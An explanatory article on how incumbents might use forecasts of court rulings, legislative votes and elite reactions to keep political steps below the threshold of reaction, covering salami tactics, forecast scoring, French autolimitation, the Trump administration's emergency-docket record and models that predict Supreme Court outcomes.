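# Predicting court rulings, legislative votes and elite reactions in order to calibrate political steps

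## What does it mean to keep a political step below the point of reaction?

An incumbent, the person or party holding executive power, keeps a political step below the point of reaction by choosing each measure so that no court, legislature or group of allies finds it worth stopping, even if the measures together add up to something they would have stopped. The incumbent thus adds to its power in many small moves instead of one large one. Dissolving a legislature gives judges, legislators and the incumbent's own allies an obvious occasion to act, while extending an emergency decree by another month often does not.

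To deliberately keep a step below the point of reaction, an incumbent needs forecasts of how judges will rule, how legislators will vote and which allies will break away. Lawyers, party managers and advisers have long supplied such judgements. Statistical models and AI systems now supply them too, often as explicit probabilities that outsiders can check against events. How precisely an incumbent could size a step depends on how accurate the forecasts are and whether they cover what the incumbent needs to know.

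### Salami tactics and anticipated reactions

The method is commonly called salami tactics. Writers usually trace the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who in the late 1940s described cutting away the rival Smallholders' Party slice by slice. The best-known analysis is "The Art of Commitment", a chapter in the American economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). In Schelling's example, a parent forbids a child to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper. No breach is much larger than the one the parent has just allowed.

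Schelling argued that the tactic works because commitments are vague. Nobody can define a commitment in every detail, so some violations are too small for anyone to act on, and it is usually unclear how large a violation would have to be to prompt action. If violations also range continuously from minor trespasses to major affronts, an intruder can try something small and call it an accident if anyone resists. If nobody does, the intruder repeats it on a larger scale and treats the earlier silence as a precedent.

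Schelling also warned that "Salami tactics do not always work." The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time before the United States responded in 1962, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold for reacting. He argued that uncertainty about the threshold can deter small steps as well as invite them, if the defender has a reputation for sometimes reacting to small things.

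Three decades earlier, in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, the political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937) had described the other side of the same behaviour, which he called the rule of anticipated reactions. Influence mostly works invisibly, because people adjust their conduct to the response they expect. Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, who recalled only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, on which public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy. Friedrich replied that the officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and that they avoided reversals by guessing correctly. He therefore took a rare reversal as a sign that whoever forced it probably shapes many other decisions without visibly intervening. He returned to the rule in a chapter of his later book *Man and His Government*.

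Together, the two accounts leave open who controls whom. A government that cuts a decree from a year to 90 days because it expects to lose in court has yielded to the court, even though no case was heard. If it then renews the decree three times, it gets almost the full year it wanted. Friedrich's account fits if the judges' tolerance doesn't change and they count the renewals together, while Schelling's fits if each unopposed renewal makes the next one look normal.

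### Where the threshold lies

The response threshold of an institution or group is the size or kind of step at which it would act to stop or punish the incumbent. In a body that decides by counting votes, one member's tolerance sets the threshold. In an invented example, a decree extends emergency powers, and the nine judges of a court would tolerate extensions of at most 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 200, 300, 400 and 500 days respectively. Striking the decree down takes five votes. A 90-day extension survives because only four judges object, while a 365-day extension falls because seven do. The court's threshold is 120 days, the limit of the fifth least tolerant judge. That judge is the pivotal actor, the person whose choice decides whether the institution acts. If stopping a step takes *k* votes, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest tolerance in the body.

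Real courts require different numbers of votes for different decisions. According to the US Supreme Court's *A Reporter's Guide to Applications*, four Justices can agree to hear a case, but five must agree to grant a stay, an order that puts a lower court's ruling on hold. The Court handles requests for stays and other urgent applications on its emergency docket, usually without full briefing or oral argument. Besides whether the lower court was right, the *Reporter's Guide* lists the chance that four Justices will agree to review the case, whether refusing a stay would cause irreparable harm and, in close cases, the balance of interests between the parties and the public. A Justice can therefore think a measure is unlawful and still decline to intervene early.

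A simple majority can reject a bill in a legislature, but reversing something a president has already done can take a larger one. The US Constitution requires two thirds of each house to override a veto, and two thirds of the senators present to remove a president after impeachment. With all 100 senators voting, the pivotal senator is then the 67th rather than the 51st, and normally belongs to the president's own party. Forecasters therefore have to predict defection, which is a vote or public act against the incumbent by a member of the incumbent's own camp.

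Allies such as ministers, generals and party donors take no formal vote, and each watches the others. If five ministers all object to a step but each would resign only after two colleagues had, nobody resigns. If two of them come to believe that the rest are about to go, all five may leave. A forecaster who knew every minister's private opinion of the step would still not know the threshold for a reaction, because it also depends on what the ministers believe about one another.

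### What an incumbent would have to forecast

The length of an emergency decree is a convenient example because it is a single number that the incumbent picks. Friedrich also counted the precise time limit among the areas where modern constitutions restrain emergency powers inadequately. Suppose the incumbent is choosing between 30, 90 and 365 days. To know which a court would let stand, the incumbent needs answers to five questions.

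| Question | Why the length matters |
|---|---|
| Does anyone challenge the decree? | A 30-day decree may expire before a person with the right to sue has found lawyers and filed. |
| Who decides? | A longer decree leaves time for appeals, and so for more judges to become involved. |
| When do they decide? | A ruling in the fourth month comes too late to stop a 90-day decree but cuts a 365-day one short. |
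| How do they decide? | Judges may rule on an urgent request within days or after a full hearing, and apply different tests in each. |
| With what remedy? | The court may strike the decree down, suspend it, shorten it, or call it unlawful and leave its effects in place. |

One Justice or all nine may decide an emergency application to the US Supreme Court. The application goes first to the Justice assigned to the federal circuit it came from. That Justice may refer it to all nine and, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, may ask the other side for a reply, sometimes within days.

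Uncertainty accumulates along such a chain. A forecaster who answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In practice, errors tend to occur together, which would raise that figure, and some answers may not matter, because the remedy is irrelevant if nobody sues. But predicting judges' votes well covers only part of what the incumbent wants to know, which also requires separate forecasts for the legislature and the allies.

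### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out correct, is the most common measure, but it is easy to misread when the predicted event is rare. In the standard example, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for regions of the United States in 1884. The counts in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* show that 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. This naive benchmark, the accuracy reached by always predicting the most common outcome, was higher than Finley's accuracy because the base rate of tornadoes, meaning how often they occur in general, was so low. Yet Finley's forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the naive rule would have caught none. An incumbent looking for the rare hostile ruling likewise cares more about missed events than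 about overall accuracy.

Suppose courts hear challenges to 100 decrees and uphold 80 of them. A model that predicts "upheld" every time is 80% accurate but does no better than the base rate. Accuracy figures for predictions about real courts also need to be compared with the base rate.

Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and they need a different score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that now bears his name. In its common form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and what happened, with *x* equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

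Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score when there are two.) If we measure accuracy by how often the outcome a forecaster thought more likely occurred, three forecasters of the same 100 rulings can be equally accurate but have different Brier scores.

| Stated chance that the court strikes the decree down | Accuracy | Brier score |
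|---|---|---|
| 0% in every case | 80% | 0.20 |
| 20% in every case | 80% | 0.16 |
| 4% in 50 cases, of which 2 fall; 36% in 50 cases, of which 18 fall | 80% | 0.134 |

Only the forecaster in the last row can tell safer decrees from riskier ones. The forecaster in the middle row knows only the base rate. Brier recommended that forecasters without skill state this general frequency every time instead of treating the most likely result as certain.

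The forecasters in the lower two rows are both calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts can be calibrated in one part of the scale but not in another. In forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, the events given a 75% chance happened 75% of the time, but two of the eight events given no chance also happened. The overall Brier score, 0.199, doesn't distinguish between errors at different points on the scale. Errors near zero matter most to an incumbent who acts only when the forecast shows almost no risk.

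A model's answers about particular cases can also change while its overall score stays almost the same. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested language models on judgements about contracts. When one small model assessed statements one at a time instead of 17 together, it changed 87 of its 510 answers, but the number of correct answers only fell from 399 to 395. Anyone relying on a single answer could therefore have received the opposite one.

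### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a change

All these scores show how well someone predicts what will happen to a measure as it stands. To size a step, an incumbent has to know how the outcome would differ if the measure were different. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the distinction with rain. An official deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, but an official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing changes that chance. Similarly, a newspaper planning its coverage of a ruling only needs to predict the ruling, while an incumbent choosing between 90 and 365 days needs to know how that choice would change the outcome.

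*Everything Is Prediction* writes p(y | x) for what a predictive model estimates, the chance of outcome y among cases in which x happened to hold. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires p(y | do(x)), the chance of y if somebody sets x. However accurate the model is, getting the second from the first requires assumptions about why x took the values it did. An invented record of 200 decrees shows how much the two can differ. Each cell gives the number of decrees that courts struck down.

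| Extension | In wartime | In peacetime | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 20 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Long | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

A model given only the length of each decree would assign a 15% risk to long extensions and 25% to short ones. Both figures are perfectly calibrated on this record. But an incumbent who relied on these figures to lengthen a peacetime decree would double the risk from 30% to 60%, since most long extensions in the record survived because of the war and despite their length.

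Recording whether there was a war solves the problem here, but in politics the relevant circumstance often goes unrecorded. The rule of anticipated reactions makes this worse. Past governments had already limited their decrees to what they thought judges would accept, so the record contains few steps near the threshold, and those few may come from governments with some private reason for confidence. *From algorithms to action*, an article on cancer care, describes a related difficulty with prediction models of this kind. They rest on the assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before, so they cannot show what a new policy based on the model would do. A court model trained on past decrees likewise rests on the assumption that incumbents keep choosing decrees as they used to.

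The information that best predicts a reaction may also be of little use for deciding how to change a political step. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves, for a simplified setting with yes-or-no variables, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. For instance, knowing which president appointed the judges might help greatly in predicting a ruling but not show which clause of a decree to soften.

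Changing one input, say from 90 days to 365, shows how a model's prediction shifts, based on what it learned from past decisions. Finding out whether judges would respond the same way takes an experiment or a defensible causal argument. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) tested a model of criminal court proceedings by replacing one feature of a case at a time and holding the rest fixed. A defendant's number of prior cases had the largest effect, shifting the predicted probabilities by 0.0032 on average.

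Language models might help because they can read the altered text itself. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the right alterations. They changed a legally material fact in Chinese criminal cases, such as intent or the amount of money involved, and checked whether the model changed the statutes it applied. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should, and 0.69 for then choosing the correct statutes. In a harsher test, which added misleading but legally irrelevant material to the case, its answers stayed the same only about 6% of the time, so part of the 0.74 may reflect a readiness to change the answer after almost any edit. Combining the model with a program that checked each statute's formal conditions raised the scores to 0.84 and 0.77, and stability under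 misleading additions to 26%. That method depends on written rules with definite elements, and no comparable rules exist for the number of days a fifth judge would tolerate.

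## Do governments already fit their moves to the reactions they expect?

Governments estimated what judges and legislators would tolerate long before they had statistical models. Such a model therefore helps an incumbent only if it improves on the estimates that ministers, presidents and their lawyers already make. Political scientists have studied this behaviour in France and the United States, and the second Trump administration has added many closely tallied cases since January 2025.

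### Trimming bills in France

France offers clear evidence that incumbents change the step itself. The Constitutional Council, which has nine appointed members, can review a bill after parliament passes it and before the president signs it. Until 1974, only the president, the prime minister and the presidents of the two houses could send it a bill. A constitutional amendment then gave the same right to any 60 deputies or 60 senators, so an opposition that had lost the vote could still take the bill to the Council.

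In *The Birth of Judicial Politics in France* (1992), Alec Stone Sweet described how ministers and their majorities began to remove or rewrite provisions that they expected the Constitutional Council to strike down. He called this autolimitation, or self-limitation. Government lawyers compared a draft with the Council's earlier decisions, and the Council of State, which advises the government on its bills, warned of weak points. Opposition members then announced in debate which articles they would challenge, and the majority decided which of those articles to give up. The Council thus shaped laws it never ruled on, much as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would suggest.

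The French procedure also made forecasting unusually easy. Three of the five questions an incumbent has to answer about a decree were close to settled: the opposition would probably challenge any major bill, the Council would decide, and it had a month to do so. Ministers mainly had to forecast how the Council would rule and what it would do to the text.

Ministers still misjudged what the Constitutional Council would accept. In January 1982 it accepted the new Socialist government's plan to nationalise banks and large industrial groups but struck down the terms for compensating shareholders. The government rewrote the formula, at a considerably higher price, and passed the bill. The ruling showed ministers roughly where the limit lay. They don't learn this from successful autolimitation, in which the government removes a clause before anyone can challenge it. Drafting records can show that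 ministers trimmed a bill, but not whether they trimmed it more than they needed to.

### Acting alone in the United States

William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) offers a theory of similar behaviour by US presidents, who can issue executive orders without waiting for Congress. The president moves first, and anyone who objects has to undo the result. Congress must pass a bill and override any veto, and courts can act only if somebody sues.

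A simplified example shows how this sets a limit. Suppose a policy can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, existing law puts it at 40 and the president wants 90. Suppose also that the 100 senators are lined up by the policy they prefer, starting with those furthest from the president, and that the 67th prefers 60. The House works the same way. The president can safely issue an order that moves the policy to 60, because only 66 senators want anything lower and overriding a veto takes 67 votes. If the order moved it to 70, all 67 would vote for a bill that sets it at 60. If judges read existing law as allowing at most 55, the president has to stop at 55.

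According to this theory, presidents should act alone most often when Congress is too divided to respond. Howell counted significant executive orders since the 1940s and found, as the theory predicts, that presidents issued more of them when the majority in Congress was small or split. Howell also collected court challenges to executive orders and found that presidents won more than 80% of them. This may mean that presidents avoided orders that courts were likely to strike down, but presidents would also win this often if judges tended to defer to them.

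Later evidence on the courts is less favourable to the theory. *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism* (Farrier, 2026) cites a study by Evert, Kaufman and Rogowski of almost 80 years of presidential directives, which found no evidence that presidents' use of unilateral action responds to the ideological make-up of the judiciary. If presidents fitted their orders closely to the judges they faced, a friendlier bench should have encouraged them. They may have issued bolder orders but not more of them, which would be hard to see in aggregate data. Still, there is better evidence that presidents anticipate Congress than that they anticipate courts.

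### The emergency docket in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, President Trump issued 225 executive orders and 114 proclamations and declared 10 national emergencies. According to Farrier, these actions led to about 600 legal challenges, and about 30% of district court decisions went against the administration or halted its actions while the cases continued.

In early October 2025 Fox News reported that the administration had taken only about a fifth of the adverse rulings against it to the Supreme Court, without giving the underlying count. It still filed far more emergency applications than its predecessors. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University who tracks the docket, counted 19 in its first 20 weeks, as many as the Biden administration filed in four years. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations filed eight between them in 16 years. Walker's *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow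 docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (2026) reported that the second Trump administration filed its 41st on September 28, 2026, equalling the total for Trump's first term. The pace had slowed by then. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) put the total at 33 in early March, which leaves about eight for the following seven months.

Fritze, in *Nobody asked*, a report for CNN, put the administration's success rate on the emergency docket in 2025 at 80%. Other counts differ, mostly because their compilers chose different cases and different definitions of a win:

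- Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, used only applications with a clear outcome.
- Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration's requests* (2025) treated only full grants as wins.
- Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) included orders on requests from the administration's opponents and left out requests on which the Justices delayed a decision.
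- Farrier counted partial wins, but compared them with all applications filed, including withdrawn and pending ones.
- The Daily Record's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* (2026) gave a running total for the second term.
- Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications* covers the federal government's applications over the latest twelve months.

| Count | Period | In the administration's favour | Share |
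|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Term ending October 5, 2025 | 19 of 21 | 90% |
| Ballotpedia | To October 1, 2025 | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| SCOTUSblog | 2025 | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Bloomberg Law | January 20, 2025 to January 20, 2026 | 21 of 27 | 78% |
| Farrier | To late December 2025 | 23 of 32 | 72% |
| The Daily Record | Second term to early July 2026 | 21 of 27 | 78% |
| Supreme Court Report | Twelve months to October 2026 | 6 of 12 | 50% |

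A few disputed cases account for much of the gap. The administration had wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, and the Justices ordered it to "facilitate" his return but gave it some relief on other points. Davis codes that application as granted, but The Daily Record lists the order among the rulings that went against Trump. Vladeck considers two of the grants, Abrego Garcia and a case on deportations under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, to be defeats on the main questions. Counting both as losses would reduce Davis's figure from 90% to 81%. The Harvard law professor Richard Re told Bloomberg Law that a delayed decision is also a form of defeat, since it leaves the lower court's order in place. If the delay in the case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump tried to fire, also counts as a loss, the figure drops to 77%.

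A delay in court can also end in a win for the government. Vladeck's *217. The Virtues and Vices of "Certiorari Before Judgment"* describes how, in March 2026, the Justices agreed to hear two cases about ending deportation protections for Haitians and Syrians but put off the administration's requests for immediate relief. The Court later let the government end the protections for Haitians, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (2026). A count of the administration's wins and losses would therefore have recorded a setback in April but a win in July.

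The 50% in the last row is uncertain because Supreme Court Report, which takes applicants and rulings from captions and docket entries, seems to miss some grants. For docket numbers from the 2024–25 term, it lists 10 granted federal applications, while Davis's index lists 14. But other evidence also suggests that the Court now grants relief less often. Vladeck (2026) counted 21 grants of emergency relief to all applicants in the 2025–26 term in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, down from 31 the term before, although the number of rulings hardly changed.

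For anyone building a model, these figures set the naive benchmark, at about 80% for 2025 and perhaps much less for 2026.

### Why selective appeals inflate a win rate

The Solicitor General, the Justice Department official who represents the government before the Supreme Court, decides which of the government's lower-court losses to take there. In *The Solicitor General's Utility Function*, the law professor Dan Epps (2026) uses a hypothetical to show how much this choice can affect the government's record at the Court. Suppose the government loses 100 cases in the lower courts. In 30 of them it has strong arguments and an 80% chance of winning at the Supreme Court, and in the other 70 it has only a 30% chance.

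| Cases appealed | Expected wins | Win rate at the Supreme Court | Lower-court defeats left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 strong ones | 24 | 80% | 76 |
| All 100 | 45 | 45% | 55 |

The Justices and the government's policies are the same in both rows. By appealing everything, the government nearly doubles its victories, but its win rate falls from 80% to 45%. A high win rate can come from careful selection, even if most of the government's steps remain blocked. On the reported figures, an administration that appeals a fifth of its defeats and wins 80% of those appeals reverses about 16% of its defeats this way. This is only a rough guide, because the administration can also win in the appeals courts, and one Supreme Court decision can affect many other cases.

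Epps was puzzled that the Solicitor General, John Sauer, didn't appeal more often. Limited staff or a wish to protect the government's credibility with the Justices might be reasons, though Epps doubted that either fully explained it. Sauer might also have been protecting his reputation, or a job that public defeats would put at risk. Epps suggested that the administration may have been too cautious, since Justices who want to avoid always ruling for or against one side might also grant some of the weaker requests. An office that appeals only its strongest cases learns little about how far the Court would go in the others.

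The Justice Department explains its record differently. One official told Reuters that many of the requests concern immigration and the federal workforce, areas in which the Justices have traditionally deferred to presidents. A department spokesperson told Walker that the record reflects how often lower courts have blocked lawful policies without justification. The first explanation is compatible with selection, because a lawyer choosing promising appeals would prefer areas where judges defer. The second fits less well with the small share of defeats that the department appealed, although it may have had other reasons not to appeal some rulings.

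Selection can't explain everything either, since earlier administrations also chose their cases. According to Vladeck, Biden's administration won at least partial relief in 10 of its 19 applications (53%) and Trump's first in 28 of 41 (68%). Vladeck argues that the Justices now give less weight to the harm a policy does to the people it affects, and that the Justice Department takes advantage of this by attacking procedural weaknesses in lower-court rulings. A Justice can then side with the government without finding the policy lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has said that her conservative colleagues often presume that blocking a government policy causes irreparable harm, which makes it much harder for the other side to win (Whitehurst, *Trump administration's volume of emergency docket appeals 'unprecedented,' Sotomayor says*). The 80% rate therefore reflects both the lawyers' foresight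 and the Court's sympathy, but it doesn't show how much is due to each.

### Choosing an appeal and designing a step

Choosing which defeats to appeal is much easier than judging how far a policy can go and still survive in court, because the Solicitor General has information that an official drafting an order lacks. By the time of the appeal decision, opponents have made their arguments and at least one judge has explained a ruling against the policy. Appeals judges may also have shown how the Justices are likely to divide. Bloomberg Law found four cases from the federal appeals court in Washington in which Trump appointees sat on the panel before the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Those judges sided with the government in all four.

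The two tasks also have different uses. A French minister who expected trouble could rewrite the clause and keep the rest of the bill. A Solicitor General who expects to lose can avoid a damaging precedent by not appealing, but the lower court's order stays in force. Lawyers can sometimes appeal on a narrower question, which is closer to design. In 2025, according to WBHM's *Supreme Court faces new headwinds with roughly two weeks left*, the administration knew it would probably lose on whether Trump could restrict birthright citizenship, so it asked the Justices only whether judges could block the policy nationwide. It won on that question 6–3, with the order unchanged.

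The administration's many defeats in the district courts suggest that it was not limiting its steps to what judges there would accept. It may have been counting on the Supreme Court, where it expected a friendlier majority. But it didn't take most of its defeats to the Supreme Court, so it evidently didn't expect to win them all there.

Administrations of both parties avoid unfavourable judges. William Jay, a former lawyer in the Solicitor General's office, told Fritze that the Biden administration may have filed few uninvited briefs because it didn't want the current Court to decide those cases. That is good evidence that the administration anticipated how the Court would rule, but it again concerns lawsuits, and we can learn little from it about how Biden's officials designed their policies.

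### Two steps that failed

In autumn 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops from Illinois and Texas to the Chicago area to protect immigration agents. Lower courts restricted the deployment, and in October the administration asked the Supreme Court to lift the restrictions. On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court refused because it found the government unlikely to succeed on the merits. The administration needed five votes, but only Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch publicly dissented. According to *Updating The Wall of Receipts For President Trump's Three Appointees* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result and Justice Barrett didn't write an opinion.

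If the Solicitor General was appealing only the cases he thought he could win, he misjudged this one, despite being an expert who had seen the lower courts' reasons and had won most of his earlier applications. The administration also told the Justices that federal agents' lives were at risk. He might have expected that argument to carry weight with a Court that had often accepted the administration's claims of harm.

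The administration's next move looks more like autolimitation. On December 31 Trump announced that he was withdrawing the troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, where the governors opposed them. Troops remained in Memphis and New Orleans, where the governors had agreed, and in Washington, where Trump needed no local consent. Trump said that the Guard had done its job. Alan Morrison, in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Says Never Mind on the National Guard*, thought the administration had more likely seen further legal defeats coming. If he is right, the administration learned where the threshold was by crossing it, then pulled back to places where it faced less resistance.

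The birthright citizenship order is a different kind of failure, because many people expected it. Trump signed the order on the day of his second inauguration. It sought to deny automatic citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. Montana Public Radio's *Supreme Court deals some blows to Trump's agenda* (2026) described its legal basis as a long shot. By June 2025 no judge had accepted it, and in December Washington Examiner's *Trump faces more tough decisions at the Supreme Court* still expected a difficult fight. In June 2026 the Court ruled against the order in *Trump v. Barbara*.

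The forecast of a defeat was correct, but it did not show how close the administration came to winning on the constitutional question. The Associated Press reported that six Justices ruled against the order, yet four, one short of a majority, accepted the administration's reading of the 14th Amendment, under which the Constitution would permit such limits. At least one of those four must have voted against the order anyway.

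Neither case shows a government measuring a response threshold and stopping just below it. In the Chicago case the administration's lawyers seem to have misjudged the Court, while on birthright citizenship the White House went ahead despite clear warnings. A better forecast might have prevented the defeat over Chicago, but it would have made less difference to the one over birthright citizenship.

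### Why an incumbent may cross a threshold knowingly

Losing in court can cost less than never trying. Let *q* be the chance of losing, *T* the number of months a step stays in force before the ruling, *b* the gain in each of those months, *B* the further gain if the step survives and *C* the cost of losing. On average the incumbent comes out ahead if:

bT + (1 − q)B > qC

Suppose the incumbent expects a 90% chance of losing, with *b* = 1, *B* = 50 and *C* = 10. If the step stays in force for ten months, the left side is 15 and the right side 9, so the incumbent gains on average from a step that will probably be struck down. If a judge blocks it on the first day, the left side drops to 5 and the incumbent loses on average, so the speed of a ruling can matter as much as its content.

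A government can also keep some gains after losing in court. Carolyn Shapiro, who directs an institute on the Supreme Court at Chicago-Kent College of Law, told Bloomberg Law that for many people the Court's interim orders are effectively final. The government can't easily reverse a deportation or rebuild an office after its staff have found other jobs. Trump's tariffs stayed in force during the litigation until the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026.

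The birthright order doesn't fit this explanation, since it was blocked for most of the time before the ruling. Its value was probably political. Trump had promised the policy during the campaign, and signing it on his first day showed supporters that he meant it. Politicians can also use a hostile ruling in their next campaign. A White House spokesperson answered Walker's questions about the emergency docket by blaming "activist lower court judges". When the Court upheld a Mississippi law on late-arriving mail ballots in 2026, Trump used the defeat to press Congress for new voting legislation, according to Montana Public Radio.

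An incumbent may also break a rule to get it changed. Since 1935 a Supreme Court precedent had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. Trump dismissed several of them anyway. Lower courts applied the precedent and blocked him, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the cases continued. In June 2026 it overruled the precedent 6–3, as CBS News' *How the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's agenda* reported. A correct forecast that the first judge would rule against the dismissals would therefore have been a poor reason for Trump to hold back.

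Changing the judges is a more drastic option. After the Supreme Court struck down several of his New Deal laws, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 for the power to appoint up to six more Justices, but the Senate shelved the bill. An incumbent who expects a hostile ruling and has enough votes in the legislature might plan to replace the court's majority.

Finally, an incumbent may doubt that a ruling will bind them. Reuters reported in March 2026 that critics and some judges believed officials were sometimes defying district court orders. The possibility of defiance can also affect the ruling itself. Vladeck suggests that some Justices may have granted the administration's more routine requests to save their authority for larger confrontations, while the White House was talking about impeaching judges and disregarding rulings. Epps likewise thinks the Court is aware of its limited political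 capital. If they are right, an incumbent who seems willing to disobey can go further before the Court responds than one who doesn't, and a model trained on how judges treated more compliant presidents would underestimate how far.

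## How accurately can models predict court rulings?

In *The Predictable Court* (2026), the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz tested a model that correctly predicted the outcome of 82% of the cases the US Supreme Court heard in one term. Someone who always guessed that the Court would reverse the lower court would have been right 73% of the time. Many published accuracy figures look less impressive when compared with a simple guess like this, and some are inflated because the model had information that wasn't available before the ruling.

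The benchmark is high because the Justices choose nearly all their cases and tend to choose ones in which they suspect the lower court was wrong. The petitioner, the side that asked the Court to review the case, has historically won at least 66% of the time (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). A reversal is a win for the government if it brought the appeal and a loss if its opponents did.

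Researchers report both vote-level accuracy, the share of judges' votes predicted correctly, and case-level accuracy, the share of case outcomes predicted correctly. In a 5–4 reversal, a forecaster who misjudges only one member of the majority gets eight of the nine votes right but the outcome wrong. A forecaster who expects all nine Justices to reverse predicts the outcome correctly but gets only five votes right. An incumbent cares mostly about the outcome, which depends on the pivotal actor.

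### Decision trees, random forests and crowds

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the term that began in October 2002. The model consisted of decision trees, which are sequences of questions about a case that end in a prediction. In an invented tree for one Justice, the first question might be whether the lower court ruled in a liberal direction. If it did, the tree predicts a vote to reverse. If it didn't, the next question is whether the petitioner is an employer, and so on. A computer chooses the questions that best separate votes to reverse from votes to affirm in past cases.

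The trees used only six facts: the federal circuit the case came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. The experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, forecast only cases in their own fields, before oral argument.

The trees and the experts each predicted about two thirds of the votes correctly. But the trees got 75% of the cases right, while individual experts got 59%, or 66% when the majority view of each case's experts was used. The trees must have made fewer errors than the experts on the votes that decided cases. The experts would probably have done better by always guessing "reverse".

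The nine Justices of 2002 had sat together since 1994, so the trees could learn from eight years of their votes. By the 2024 term, the current nine had completed only two terms together. To make up for this shorter record, Stiglitz added votes from earlier line-ups. The adapted method predicted 72% of the 2024 cases correctly, just below the naive benchmark. A new appointment can therefore make a model less useful, even if the law stays the same.

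Katz, Bommarito and Blackman tried a more general method in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017). They used a random forest, which grows many decision trees, each from a random sample of past votes and a random selection of facts, and combines their predictions. Individual trees often pick up accidental patterns, but these differ from tree to tree, so many of the errors cancel out. For each term from 1816 to 2015, the model learned only from earlier terms. It correctly predicted about 72% of votes and the outcomes of about 70% of cases. Over the last 100 years of that period, it beat an optimised version of the naive benchmark by nearly 5%.

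That model also used the date of the decision, which nobody knows in advance. The date can be informative because a divided Court often takes longer. When Stiglitz reran the method on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right with all its original information, but 73%, the same as the naive benchmark, with only what was known at oral argument. The difference is a small example of leakage, where the data a model predicts from includes information from after the event, which inflates its score.

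Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, added what the Justices said at oral argument to their model and correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015. Boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. However, they split their cases into training and test sets at random, so the training set could include other cases from the term being predicted. Stiglitz warns that this can inflate accuracy, since cases in the same term share influences such as the president's relations with the Court.

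In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which players predict pending Supreme Court cases. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 participants and found that a well-chosen crowd beat the naive benchmark. Blackman recalls in *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. Some of that may be luck, because the league has had thousands of players, and a player with a true accuracy of 75% has about a one in 20 chance of getting at least 85% of 60 cases right.

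### Texts written after the ruling

Text-based models seemed to do much better in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras and colleagues counted the words and short phrases in 584 of its judgments. They then used a support vector machine, a method that finds the combination of features that best separates two groups, to sort the cases into violations and non-violations. It was right 79% of the time on average. Always predicting the same outcome would have been right 50% of the time, because they had selected equal numbers of each.

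A lead of 29 percentage points would be far larger than anyone has achieved for the US Supreme Court. But the model used judgments finished after the cases were decided, and even a judgment's account of the facts may emphasise whatever supports the result.

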